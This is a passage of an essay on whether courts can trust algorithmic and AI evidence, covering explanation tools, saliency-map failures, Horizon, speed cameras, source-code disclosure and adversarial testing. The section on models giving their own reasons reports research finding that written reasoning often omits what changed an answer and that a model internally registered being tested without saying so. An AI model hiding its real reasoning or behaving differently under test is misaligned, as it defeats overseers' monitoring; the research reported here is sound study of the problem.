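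Voice comparison has the same weakness. In an example from Durán and colleagues, both recordings are clearly of women, but the expert did not restrict the comparison to women's voices. A man and a woman are easy to tell apart, so including such pairs makes high scores between different speakers look rarer than they are, and the ratio comes out too high. The expert can avoid this without knowing how the network calculates its scores, but does need some idea of what affects them, and to that extent the method still depends on understanding.

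### Criminals' faces

Durán and colleagues do not think accuracy is enough, and illustrate this with a 2016 study by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang. Wu and Zhang trained a neural network on more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network classified 89.5 percent of faces correctly as "criminal" or "non-criminal". Its AUC was 0.954, which means it would rank a random criminal above a random non-criminal about 95 percent of the time. Durán mistakenly treats the AUC as the share of photographs the network classified correctly.

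Durán and colleagues reject the network's result mainly because no sound science connects faces with criminality. Even if someone explained which distances between facial features the network used, its answers would be no more believable. This is a good argument against treating an explanation as proof of reliability.

Wu and Zhang's study is a weaker argument for requiring scientific support for accurate outputs, because it also failed as a test. Law enforcement supplied the photographs of criminals, while the others came from a web search, so the network could have learned to tell the two sources apart. Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels as a check, and its accuracy fell to 48 percent. That check could not expose the flaw, because random labels break the link between the label and the photograph's source as well as any link between the label and the face.

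Scientific knowledge still matters, because it affects how likely it is that a good result comes from a flaw nobody has noticed. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is 1 chance in 1,000 that faces reveal criminality. If they do, a network will pass a given test 90 percent of the time. If they do not, it will still pass 20 percent of the time because of some flaw in the pictures. After a pass, the probability that faces reveal criminality is:

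(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.2) ≈ 0.004

Someone might start out 99 percent confident that faces reveal identity, and the same test result would raise that to 99.8 percent. On this view, a lack of scientific support is a reason to demand more and better tests, which lower the 20 percent. It need not rule the evidence out for good, since scientific opinion about what is plausible can change.

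### Rare but serious errors

The philosopher Paul Humphreys accepted that people have to judge algorithms by their reliability, but he denied that a high proportion of correct outputs is sufficient. He argued that one grave error can be enough to withdraw trust, even if such errors are too rare to affect the overall rate. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* gives the example of a face recognition system with a flawless history that then identifies the wrong suspect. It also discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its guidance software had worked on Ariane 4, but on Ariane 5 the number for horizontal velocity was too large for the space meant to store it.

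Durán replies that such errors occur when a reliability indicator is inadequate, incorrect or missing. He proposes conditions for suspending, revising or overriding trust without waiting for a disaster. For Ariane 5, the missing indicator was a check that the old software suited the new rocket's flight.

The reply works well for the rocket, because the error was rare only among Ariane 4 flights and would have happened again on any flight with the same trajectory. The wrong suspect is a harder case. If one false identification were always enough to withdraw trust, no forensic method would be trusted, since even the FBI's fingerprint study found six false identifications. It is more useful to find out whether the error belongs to a recognizable group of cases, such as faces partly covered by masks. If it does, the error rate for that group may be very high, and the overall rate was misleading.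 If it looks like an isolated accident, the measured error rate already allows for it, but a jury should still hear that rate before convicting anyone.

### Which indicators count, and who checks them

Durán and colleagues acknowledge three difficulties with their list of indicators. Some indicators may be unavailable, for example because a company will not disclose how it trained its system. When only a few are available, those few can dominate the assessment, a problem they call the "tyranny of the few". Nobody has an objective way to weigh one indicator against another, so two careful experts could disagree about which of two systems is more reliable.

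When technical information is missing, one suggestion is to put more emphasis on social indicators and experts' judgment. This is risky in court, because acceptance of a method is good evidence only when the people who accept it have seen its results. The social indicators for fingerprint examiners were favourable throughout the century before the FBI's first large test, and they would have been just as favourable if that test had gone badly.

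An algorithm may also be reliable in one place and not in another. Durán gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It succeeded in the American market, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs agreed with local doctors' best judgment. This disagreement shows that its American reputation was not enough to show it was reliable elsewhere, though it does not prove that the software was wrong.

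Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that computational reliabilism assesses the wrong thing. A court relies on what a person came to believe after seeing an output, so the reliability of the whole process also depends on that person. They describe a robot that explores dangerous rooms for the police and labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may take this as certain, while somebody who knows the system's limits will be more cautious, so the same output can lead to reliable beliefs in one user and unreliable ones in another. Durán has since agreed that the process is broader than the algorithm, though Schmidt and Blatt say he has not worked out the consequences. One consequence is that forensic science researchers should test the examiner and the software together.

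Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the required reliability should rise with the stakes. If entering a contaminated room does 99 times as much harm as staying out of a safe one, an officer should enter only when the probability that the room is safe exceeds 99 percent. Neither computational reliabilism nor Rule 702 sets such a threshold.

Most users cannot assess a system themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. A certifier would need what they call a construction model, which lists the system's main parts, the problems its developers foresee and what they have done about them. This requirement partly supports Garrett and Rudin's position, since a certifier who knows how a system is built has a better idea of where it might fail.

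Certification is good evidence of reliability only if the certification process is itself reliable, so someone has to check the certifier's results as well. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* makes the general point that trust in an AI system is justified only if it results from a reliable process of assessment. A drug dog's certificate, for example, means little if the handler knew where the drugs were during the certification test.

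### How a tool explains a model it cannot open

Many developers try to avoid the choice between accuracy and understanding by keeping the opaque model and adding a post-hoc explanation. This is an account of an output that a separate tool, or the model itself, produces afterwards, and it may not match the real calculation. For images, the usual form is a feature-attribution map, or heatmap. One simple way to make one is to cover parts of the picture:

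1. The tool gives an X-ray to the model and records its score for pneumonia, say 0.90.
2. It covers one small square of the picture with grey and records the new score.
3. It subtracts the new score from the old one. If covering a corner lowers the score to 0.40, that corner gets a value of 0.50. If covering part of the left lung lowers it to 0.85, that part gets 0.05.
4. It repeats this for every square and colours the picture, with the brightest colours for the highest values.

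Other tools calculate how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A tool called LIME changes many features at random and fits a simple formula to the results. In the example Durán describes, it explains a prediction of flu by listing sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

A map of this kind can mislead even when the tool works as designed. Suppose a model answers "pneumonia" whenever it detects either of two hospital markers, and an X-ray has both. Covering either marker alone doesn't change the answer, because the other is still visible. The map therefore gives both markers a value of zero, although the model relies on nothing else.

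Some saliency maps reflect the image more than the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which destroys what it has learned, and made the maps again. Simple gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same when the team randomized the network's upper layers, so they cannot be showing what the network learned in those layers.

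*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment on the situation a court would face, in which nobody knows what the spurious feature might be. The researchers trained models to rely on features they had planted in the pictures, then checked whether three kinds of explanation would reveal the planted feature to someone who did not know about it. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the feature was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also pointed to spurious features in models that did not rely on them.

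These results fit what Lapuschkin and colleagues found with photographs of aeroplanes, where people looking at heatmaps missed a shortcut that an automated search later found. Heatmaps are most useful to someone who already has a suspicion, and that person can often test it directly.

### Models that give their own reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, which looks more like an expert's explanation than a heatmap does. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether this reasoning includes what changed the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the hint when it had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent, so a reader would usually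 have seen an argument for the answer and no sign of the hint.

Those models are now old, but written reasoning has not become a more complete record. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at working out answers without writing down the steps. OpenAI has found that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

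Some researchers try to explain a model by studying its internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model under study into an English description, and the other tries to reconstruct the numbers from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a description could let the second model recover the numbers and still mislead a human reader.

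Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's internal activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written text did not mention this. The team confirmed its case studies by other methods. It also tried the tool on a model deliberately trained to misbehave, which AI agents investigated more successfully with the tool than with the comparison methods. This experiment is the most relevant to a court because the right answer was known in advance.

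A complete account of how a large model works is still a long way off. Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break models down into understandable parts, but Lindsey explains that it has moved towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Its tools for translating internal activity into text already support the company's monitoring, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

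In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that earlier researchers misread their evidence and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right about single neurons, an expert would still have to show how those neurons combined to produce the model's answer in the case.

### The error rate of an explanation

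When a party offers a heatmap or a model's stated reasons to show that an output is sound, the party is relying on a second method. Rule 702(c) requires reliable methods, and a method should not be exempt just because its purpose is to explain another.

Researchers can measure an explanation tool's error rate in much the same way as an examiner's. They can train some models to rely on a planted feature and others not to, and then count how often the tool tells them apart. Suppose a tool raises an alarm for 60 of 100 models that rely on a spurious feature and for 20 of 100 that do not. If 30 percent of models of the kind in the case have such a fault, the probability of a fault after the tool raises no alarm is:

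(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 0.18

The clean result lowers the probability from 30 to 18 percent, which is useful but far from reassuring. These rates would apply only to the kinds of feature the researchers planted. Adebayo and colleagues' experiment suggests that a tool good at finding visible tags may be poor at finding blur.

The demand can be less strict when someone uses an explanation only to decide what to test. Lapuschkin and colleagues used heatmaps this way with the horse photographs, and their tests on the edited pictures would have exposed any error in the heatmaps. An opponent who finds a shortcut this way can put the edited pictures in evidence without the heatmap.

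In the malpractice case about the chest X-ray, a lawyer might show the jury a map with the patient's lungs highlighted in red and suggest that the network had found the disease there. Before allowing this, the judge should ask how often the same tool highlights the lungs when the network is known to be relying on the hospital's marker.

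## Presumed reliability and the right to probe a machine

Courts hear much machine evidence without asking for an error rate. They often admit data from a phone, a tracking device or a speed camera because a rule or a presumption spares the party offering it from proving that the machine is accurate. The other side then has to find a reason to doubt the machine, and its ability to do so depends on what the court lets it see and test.

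### Authentication under Rule 901(b)(9)

Every exhibit in a US federal court needs authentication, meaning evidence that it is what the party offering it says it is. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find the exhibit genuine. This is a lower standard than Rule 702, which requires the judge to find that an expert's method is more likely than not reliable.

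A party can authenticate an exhibit in several ways. One is to call a witness with knowledge. A nurse could authenticate a printout from the pneumonia network by testifying that she watched the machine produce it for this patient, even if she didn't know whether its answer was right. Another way, under Rule 901(b)(9), is to describe a process or system and show that it "produces an accurate result". This is a weak test of reliability, because the party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find the result accurate, and it can avoid the question by calling the nurse instead.

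*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, examines how federal courts used the rule between January 2020 and April 2026. A search of two legal databases found only 19 relevant opinions. The party offering the evidence relied on the rule in just two. In eight, the opponent raised it, often to argue that the other side should have used it. Courts found the evidence admissible, or potentially so, in 12 of the 19. The search could not find cases in which nobody disputed the machine or the judge wrote no opinion, so it is weak evidence of how often lawyers use the rule in routine cases.

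Almost all the opinions concerned phones, computers and similar electronics, and the judges differed in how much proof they demanded. In a 2025 case about missing mail, the Eighth Circuit accepted evidence from an Apple AirTag through a witness who did not know how the device worked. A New York federal judge was stricter about spreadsheets of encrypted messages, which someone had allegedly decrypted and organized with AI. The judge refused to approve them in advance because the government's certificate did nothing to establish their origins or reliability.

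Edward Imwinkelried, a law professor, wants to repeal Rule 901(b)(9) because accuracy belongs under Rule 702. The study suggests that repeal would disrupt little, since parties can authenticate evidence in other ways. But repeal would remove a possible check on data that a party presents without an expert. The 2026 redraft of Rule 707 would not provide that check for ordinary software, because it covers only AI.

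### The English presumption and Horizon

English law used to require a party relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The party also had to show that there were no reasonable grounds for suspecting an error caused by improper use. These requirements were in section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which the UK Government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces. In 1997 the Law Commission recommended repealing the section, and Parliament did so two years later.

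Criminal courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the Law Commission's version of the presumption, which refers to "mechanical instruments", meant by the Commission to include computers. The presumption is rebuttable. If the defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution must prove that it was working.

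The Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, using evidence from its computer accounting system, Horizon. Software faults sometimes made Horizon show false shortfalls in branch accounts. According to Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

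One of them was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. A jury convicted her in 2010 of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that subpostmasters were not IT experts and lacked the accounting skills to find the faults. They also lacked access to the system. According to Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill*, a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without that access.

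The convictions had causes besides the presumption. The Post Office failed to disclose problems it knew about, and many defendants pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Section 69 might not have protected the defendants who pleaded not guilty. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords held that a store detective could satisfy the section by testifying that the shop's tills had been working. At Misra's trial, an engineer from Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon, vouched for the system. Section 69 required that kind of assurance, but not a measurement of how often the system was wrong.

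Even a very low error rate might have misled. Suppose that 12,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts a year, and that software faults create a false shortfall in 1 account in 10,000, or about 14 a year. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 14, half of all shortfalls are false, although 99.99 percent of accounts are free of such errors. The Post Office prosecuted people whose accounts showed shortfalls, so the relevant figure was the share of shortfalls that the software had caused.

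### Slow reform in England and Wales

The government opened a call for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records. This distinction is hard to apply. Breathalyser readouts are among the excluded examples, but a breathalyser calculates its reading from a measurement. The Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* reports the Ministry of Justice's concern that making prosecutors prove every device was working could slow down cases.

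The call for evidence closed in April 2025. In March 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption through the Victims and Courts Bill. Their amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, understood that the minister preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, and Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

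The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, has moved cautiously. According to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked. They approved draft amendments for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts would encourage parties to comply with two existing sections of the Criminal Justice Act 2003. One, section 129, requires proof that the information a person gave to a machine was accurate, but expressly preserves the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. Better compliance would therefore expose a clerk's typing error more readily than a fault like Horizon's. The next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made that June, did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft amendments would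 go.

The presumption also fits trained models poorly. In the earlier example, model A responds only to a hospital's metal marker, but its hardware works and its arithmetic is correct. An engineer would find that it was "operating properly", and someone could honestly have signed a section 69 certificate for it. Probable Futures, a research project on AI in criminal justice, argued in its response to the government that both section 69 and the presumption are outdated for systems whose outputs are probabilities.

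### Speed cameras in Germany

Lord Arbuthnot told the Lords that other countries were stricter. He cited a letter in which the minister wrote that German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on them. But once a speed camera has passed its tests, it receives little scrutiny in court.

German courts call such a camera's method a *standardised measurement procedure*. The Federal Court of Justice developed the idea in the 1990s for methods whose conditions and steps are fixed firmly enough that the same circumstances should produce the same result. The national metrology institute examines the type of device, officials calibrate each one, and trained officers follow the manual. The judge then needs to state only which procedure the police used and what tolerance they deducted from the reading, and has to look further only if there are concrete signs of an error.

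This is better founded than the English presumption, because somebody has tested the device. But a driver may need the measurement data to find concrete signs of an error. In July 2019, the Constitutional Court of Saarland, one of Germany's states, considered the case of a driver fined after a reading from a Traffistar S 350. This device measures a vehicle's distance repeatedly with a laser, but it had not stored the measurements. The court held that the conviction violated the driver's rights to a fair trial and an effective defence because he could not check the reading, though the court did not find that the reading was wrong.

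The stored data could matter because an expert could use them to check the device's result. Suppose a device records a car at 40, 38, 36 and 34 metres at intervals of a tenth of a second. The car is covering 2 metres in each interval, or 20 metres per second, which is 72 kilometres per hour. If the device reported 90 kilometres per hour, an expert could find the mistake from the distances and times without knowing anything about the device's program, but not if the device had stored only the final speed.

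The Federal Constitutional Court took a more limited approach in November 2020. A driver had asked for data that existed but was not in his case file, and the lower courts had refused. The court held that the right to a fair trial includes access to such information, even for a driver who cannot yet identify an error. He must ask in good time, specify what he wants and show that it is relevant to the accusation. The court left the standardised procedure in place, so an unsupported doubt is still not enough to make a judge investigate. In 2023 it declined to hear a complaint that called for devices to store their raw data, because the driver had not adequately explained why the constitution would require it. A driver can therefore demand data that the authorities already have, but outside Saarland he has no established right to make them collect more.

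Access to raw data would be less useful against the pneumonia network, because the raw data is the X-ray. A doctor can look at the X-ray and disagree with the network's answer, but she has no formula like distance divided by time for checking the calculation. To find out whether the network relies on the marker, the opponent needs to run it on other images.

### What source code can show

American defendants more often ask for a program's source code, the instructions that its programmers wrote. The developer may reply that the code is a trade secret. CRIM_AI's *Unpacking AI Evidence and (Re-)Defining Procedural Safeguards in Digital Investigations*, a presentation from a research project in Luxembourg, reports that US courts have refused access on grounds of trade secrecy. British courts have also refused access because they thought disclosure unnecessary or too expensive.

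In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the prosecution relied on the DNA program TrueAllele, and the defense wanted to examine its code before a Frye hearing. The developer said that reading the program's roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take more than eight years. The appeals court granted the defense access to the code and related documents under a protective order limiting who could see them. It did not decide that TrueAllele was unreliable. A year later, in *People v. Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld a conviction even though the defense had not received TrueAllele's code.

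A right to inspect code is of little use if the conditions of access are too strict. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a TrueAllele case in which the vendor at first offered the defense only a read-only view on an iPad, with pen and paper for notes. A coalition of lawyers from across the country had to negotiate better terms.

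Reading a program's code can reveal faults. When a federal judge ordered disclosure of the code for the Forensic Statistical Tool, a DNA program used in New York City, a defense expert found a function that the laboratory had not disclosed. Under certain conditions, it left some locations in the genome out of the calculation. But a reader cannot work out a program's error rate from its code. As Abebe and colleagues explain, someone has to measure it by running the program on cases with known answers.

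Reading code is even less informative when most of a program's behaviour comes from training. The written part of a neural network may be quite short, and it can show:

- how the program resizes or pads an image, which could have drawn attention to the plain blue borders behind the aeroplane shortcut;
- how the developers divided the data, and whether pictures of the same patient ended up in both the training set and the test set;
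- what quantity the training program tried to reduce.

None of this would reveal that a network relies on a metal marker. Models A and B could have the same code and differ only in their parameters, because one learned from a hospital's markers and the other from lungs. A protective order like the one in *Pickett* gives the opponent access to secret code, but to test a trained model, the opponent would also need the training data and a working copy.

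### Cybercheck

Prosecutors have sometimes used output from tools that nobody outside the vendor had properly tested. Cybercheck, a tool from the Canadian company Global Intelligence, was supposed to use machine learning and publicly available data to work out where a person's devices had been at a given time. American police forces bought its reports, and prosecutors in Akron, Ohio, used them to place suspects at the scenes of killings, in some cases winning convictions. The company's founder, Adam Mosher, testified that the tool was more than 90 percent accurate, but no independent study supported that figure.

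Defense lawyers began examining Cybercheck's reports closely. Journalists reported in 2024 that the tool had produced two reports in an Akron murder case that were almost identical except for the date. One placed the suspect's device near the scene on the day of the shooting, and the other placed it there more than two weeks later. Prosecutors withdrew Cybercheck evidence in several cases after lawyers challenged it.

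The company's refusal to explain its method made Cybercheck harder to challenge, but the tool's accuracy could have been tested without an explanation. Researchers could recruit 200 volunteers whose phones record their movements, and give the company a name, a place and a time for each. The first 100 volunteers would have been at the place given, and the other 100 somewhere else. If the tool placed 90 of the first group and 60 of the second at the scene, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.5, despite a 90 percent success rate with people who were present. The volunteers should have about as much information about them online as suspects do.

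Such a test is possible only if somebody knows the tool was used. According to CRIM_AI's presentation, a case file may omit AI that only produced leads. If Cybercheck led the police to a suspect and they then found other evidence, the defense might never learn that the police had used it.

### Tests chosen by the defense

Ordinary validation studies leave the choice of test cases to researchers, who are often connected with the developer. Of the eight validation studies of TrueAllele in a draft of the NIST review, seven had the company's chief executive as a co-author, and the eighth thanked him for guidance. Abebe and colleagues want to give the choice to the defense, in a procedure they call *robust adversarial testing*:

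1. The defense assembles a pool of cases with known answers, in practice from existing validation studies.
2. The defense picks features of the defendant's case that might matter, such as three contributors to a DNA mixture and about 100 picograms of DNA. It selects the cases in the pool that share one or more of these features. Each selection is a separate test set.
3. The defense picks a measure of performance, such as the rate at which the software wrongly links people to a sample, and a threshold for passing.
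4. The software is run on every test set. It passes only if it meets the threshold on all of them.

In mathematical terms, let F be the collection of test sets, and let error(A, Q) be the error rate of software A on test set Q. The software passes with threshold t if

max error(A, Q) ≤ t, where the maximum is over all Q in F.

The defense therefore looks for the relevant test set on which the software does worst. A failure on one set counts against the software however well it does on the others. If a test set is too small for a confident estimate, Abebe and colleagues count that as a failure too. Missing data therefore works against the party that wants to use the software, whereas under the English presumption it works against the defendant.

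There are limits on the test cases and performance threshold the defense can choose. A judge could exclude results from irrelevant test cases, and a test set of only known failures would prove little. The threshold should reflect what researchers currently regard as acceptable. Abebe and colleagues give the example of software that reads handwritten digits with 80 percent accuracy, which nobody would accept now that much better programs exist. They do not specify who decides if the prosecution disputes the defense's choices, so a judge would have to decide.

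### Could it expose a spurious feature?

Robust adversarial testing can expose a spurious feature without an explanation of how the model works. Suppose the pool contains 1,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals. A metal marker appears in every scan from East Hospital and in none from West Hospital. Most East patients have pneumonia, and most West patients do not. Model A reports pneumonia whenever it detects the marker.

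| Test set | Patients with pneumonia | Healthy patients | Pneumonia detected | Healthy patients wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hospitals | 500 | 500 | 90% | 10% |
| East only | 450 | 50 | 100% | 100% |
| West only | 50 | 450 | 0% | 0% |

On the combined set, a positive result seems to be nine times as likely for a patient with pneumonia as for a healthy one. But if the patient in the case comes from East, her lawyer can measure the false positive rate on the East scans alone. The model fails completely on that measure, which would not be apparent from its 90 percent accuracy for East patients.

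The same thing happens whenever a model relies on a single spurious feature that every case in the test set has. A model that also uses genuine signs of disease would do better, but it would usually still make errors more often in such a set than in the whole pool.

However, the lawyer can select the East scans only if someone recorded which hospital each scan came from. In Zech and colleagues' example, the model detects chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs, so she would need a record of which patients had tubes. A radiologist could mark which images show tubes, but only if the lawyer thought to ask.

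Edited images can help when the records are poor. The definition allows test sets of altered cases, so the defense could add the East scans with the corners covered. To do this, it needs a working copy of the model or a supervised session in which the developer runs the images, but not the source code. The company could keep the model's parameters secret, as long as it answered enough questions and could not choose which ones.

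A lawyer who does not suspect any particular feature could have software try every recorded one, alone and in combination. This creates a statistical problem. Butler and colleagues identified more than 20 factors that affect DNA software, and 20 factors make 190 pairs. If a sound program has a 5 percent chance of failing each test by bad luck, and the tests are independent, the chance that it fails at least one of 190 is

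1 − 0.95¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.9999.

Real test sets overlap, so the tests would not be independent, but a long enough search would still probably find a failure. The defense should therefore use a stricter statistical standard when it runs many tests, or treat the first failure only as grounds for suspicion and check it on new cases. Abebe and colleagues recognize that too many narrow test sets could rule out all statistical software, but leave the right number of test sets to be decided case by case.

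The larger obstacles are practical. Some vendors refuse research licenses to independent scientists while telling judges that their products have been peer reviewed. Defendants who cannot afford an expert do not always have a clear right to a publicly funded one, and many people who know a program well work for the company that sells it. Abebe and colleagues suggest that academics prepare testing tools and sworn statements about known weaknesses that lawyers could reuse across cases. They also want governments to pay for technical staff in public defenders' offices. The Legal Aid Society of New York City already has a unit where technologists and defense lawyers work together, but most defense offices cannot afford one.

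## Individual proof and forbidden grounds

Even if a model has passed every test the defense could devise, and nobody disputes its error rate for cases like the one in court, a defendant could still object to its output in two ways. He could argue that a high probability of guilt does not prove that he in particular did anything, or that the model relies on something the law does not let courts hold against people, such as their race. Philosophers and lawyers have debated the first objection for half a century, mostly without mentioning machines. The second comes from constitutional law and the rules of evidence.

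### When 99 percent is not enough

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, discuss a stadium event that 1,000 people attended although only ten had bought tickets. Prosecutors charge one of the crowd, John, with getting in without paying, and have no other evidence about him. The probability that he is guilty is 99 percent, but most people think a court should not convict him. The same evidence would justify convicting everyone in the stadium, including the ten who paid. Yet few people would object to convicting him on a video recording that left the same 1 percent chance of a mistake.

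The puzzle also arises in civil cases, where the claimant only has to show that a claim is more likely true than false. A bus injures someone, and the only evidence about its owner is that the Blue Bus Company runs 70 percent of the buses in the area. Courts would usually refuse to hold the company liable, but would usually accept the word of an eyewitness who said it was a Blue Bus, even if such identifications were right only 70 percent of the time. Courts would blame the wrong company in 30 cases out of 100 with either kind of evidence.

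The example comes from a real accident in Winthrop, Massachusetts, in 1941. An oncoming bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car and did not stop. She sued the only company with a regular route on that street. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), the state's highest court ruled against her because it was not enough that the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured her claim.

Other courts have been less strict. Johnson King (2022), in *Sensitivity, safety, and admissibility*, describes a worker who lost his case although the defendant made 75 percent of the tyres his employer used. She contrasts this with two cases that had the opposite outcome, one where a company owned 90 percent of the trucks that carried its logo and another where a supplier had provided 90 percent of the bolts for a make of aircraft kit. On the usual reading of the civil standard, anything above 50 percent should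 be enough, but perhaps judges want a higher figure than 75.

A model can produce the same kind of evidence as a bus company's market share. At the hospital where every scan has the metal marker, model A is right 90 percent of the time only because 90 percent of the patients are ill. Vandenburgh (2023) makes the same comparison in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, using a disease that affects 2 percent of patients. A model that rarely reports the disease will nearly always be right, even if its answers have little to do with who is ill.

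### Thomson's causal connection

Most explanations of the puzzle look for something that an eyewitness provides and a market share does not. *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) suggests that it is a causal connection with the disputed fact. In the paper's example, a taxi causes an accident in a town where six in ten taxis belong to Red Cab and the rest to Green Cab. If a witness thought the taxi looked red, its being red would explain why. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would help to explain the accident. If a drunk driver crashed a red taxi into a parked car four blocks further on, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. The proportion of red taxis has no such connection with the accident.

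Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A guilty verdict leads to a penalty, so jurors act unjustly if it is only by luck that their verdict is true.
2. It is more than luck only if the facts before them guarantee guilt, through a causal connection of one of these kinds.
3. A market share has no such connection with the accident.
4. A verdict that rests on market share alone is therefore unjust, even if it happens to be correct.

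In a civil case, jurors need only think it more probable than not that they have a guarantee. In a criminal case, they must be sure of it beyond reasonable doubt. This lets Thomson answer the common objection that all evidence is ultimately statistical. She accepts that our confidence in a witness may rest on how often witnesses are right. But those statistics, unlike the town's taxi numbers, support a causal claim, that the taxi looked red because it was red. Workforce statistics can also support a causal claim. If an employer's workforce differs widely in race from the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

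Martin Smith objects in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* (2018) that a court can properly rely on a witness it has no reason to doubt, even if she is lying and her testimony therefore has no causal connection with the bus. This is not a serious problem for Thomson, because jurors can reasonably believe in a causal connection that does not exist. Thomson's first premise is harder to defend. In another of her examples, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man, Simonson independently fires five, and a single pellet kills the man. A court that refuses to convict Tice of murder avoids a verdict that could be true only by luck, but in 95 of 100 such cases it acquits the killer. Thomson admits that it is very hard to say why causally connected evidence should matter so much.

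*Just probabilities* (Lee-Stronach, 2023) tries to keep both Thomson's causal analysis and a numerical standard of proof. On this view, courts should still apply a probability threshold, but they need causal information as well as statistics to work out the probability.

### Sensitivity and incentives

Enoch and colleagues instead ask whether a belief is *sensitive*, meaning that the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. (This is different from the sensitivity of a forensic test.) If another company's bus had caused the accident, the eyewitness would probably not have said it was a Blue Bus. But the Blue Bus Company would still have owned 70 percent of the buses, so a court that relied on market share would still have found against it.

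They use a lottery to show that the point is not specific to law. Someone with one ticket in a million does not know from the odds alone that it has lost, even after the draw. Someone who reads the winning numbers in a newspaper does know, even if the chance of a misprint is also one in a million. If the ticket had won, the newspaper would most probably have printed its number, but the odds would have been the same.

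Enoch and colleagues do not think that courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask readers whether they would rather have their children live under a legal system that convicts only when the court knows the defendant is guilty, or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think preferring the first would be a kind of fetishism. They therefore give a practical reason for caring about sensitivity, which is that laws need to affect behaviour.

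Suppose a ticket costs $100 and the fine for gatecrashing is $500. If courts rely on cameras and convict 60 percent of gatecrashers and 1 percent of ticket holders, the expected fine is $300 for a gatecrasher and $5 for a ticket holder, so buying a ticket is cheaper overall. If courts convict everyone because nearly everyone is guilty, John will pay the $500 fine whether or not he buys a ticket, so he can save $100 by not buying one.

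This argument is persuasive for the stadium but weaker elsewhere, as Enoch and colleagues recognise. A would-be burglar usually knows that if he stays at home there will be no burglary, and so no statistics to use against him. A bus company is mostly deciding how much to spend on safety, and relying on market share could affect that decision too. The Blue Bus Company would pay for every unexplained accident, including the 30 percent its rivals caused, and the rivals would pay for none.

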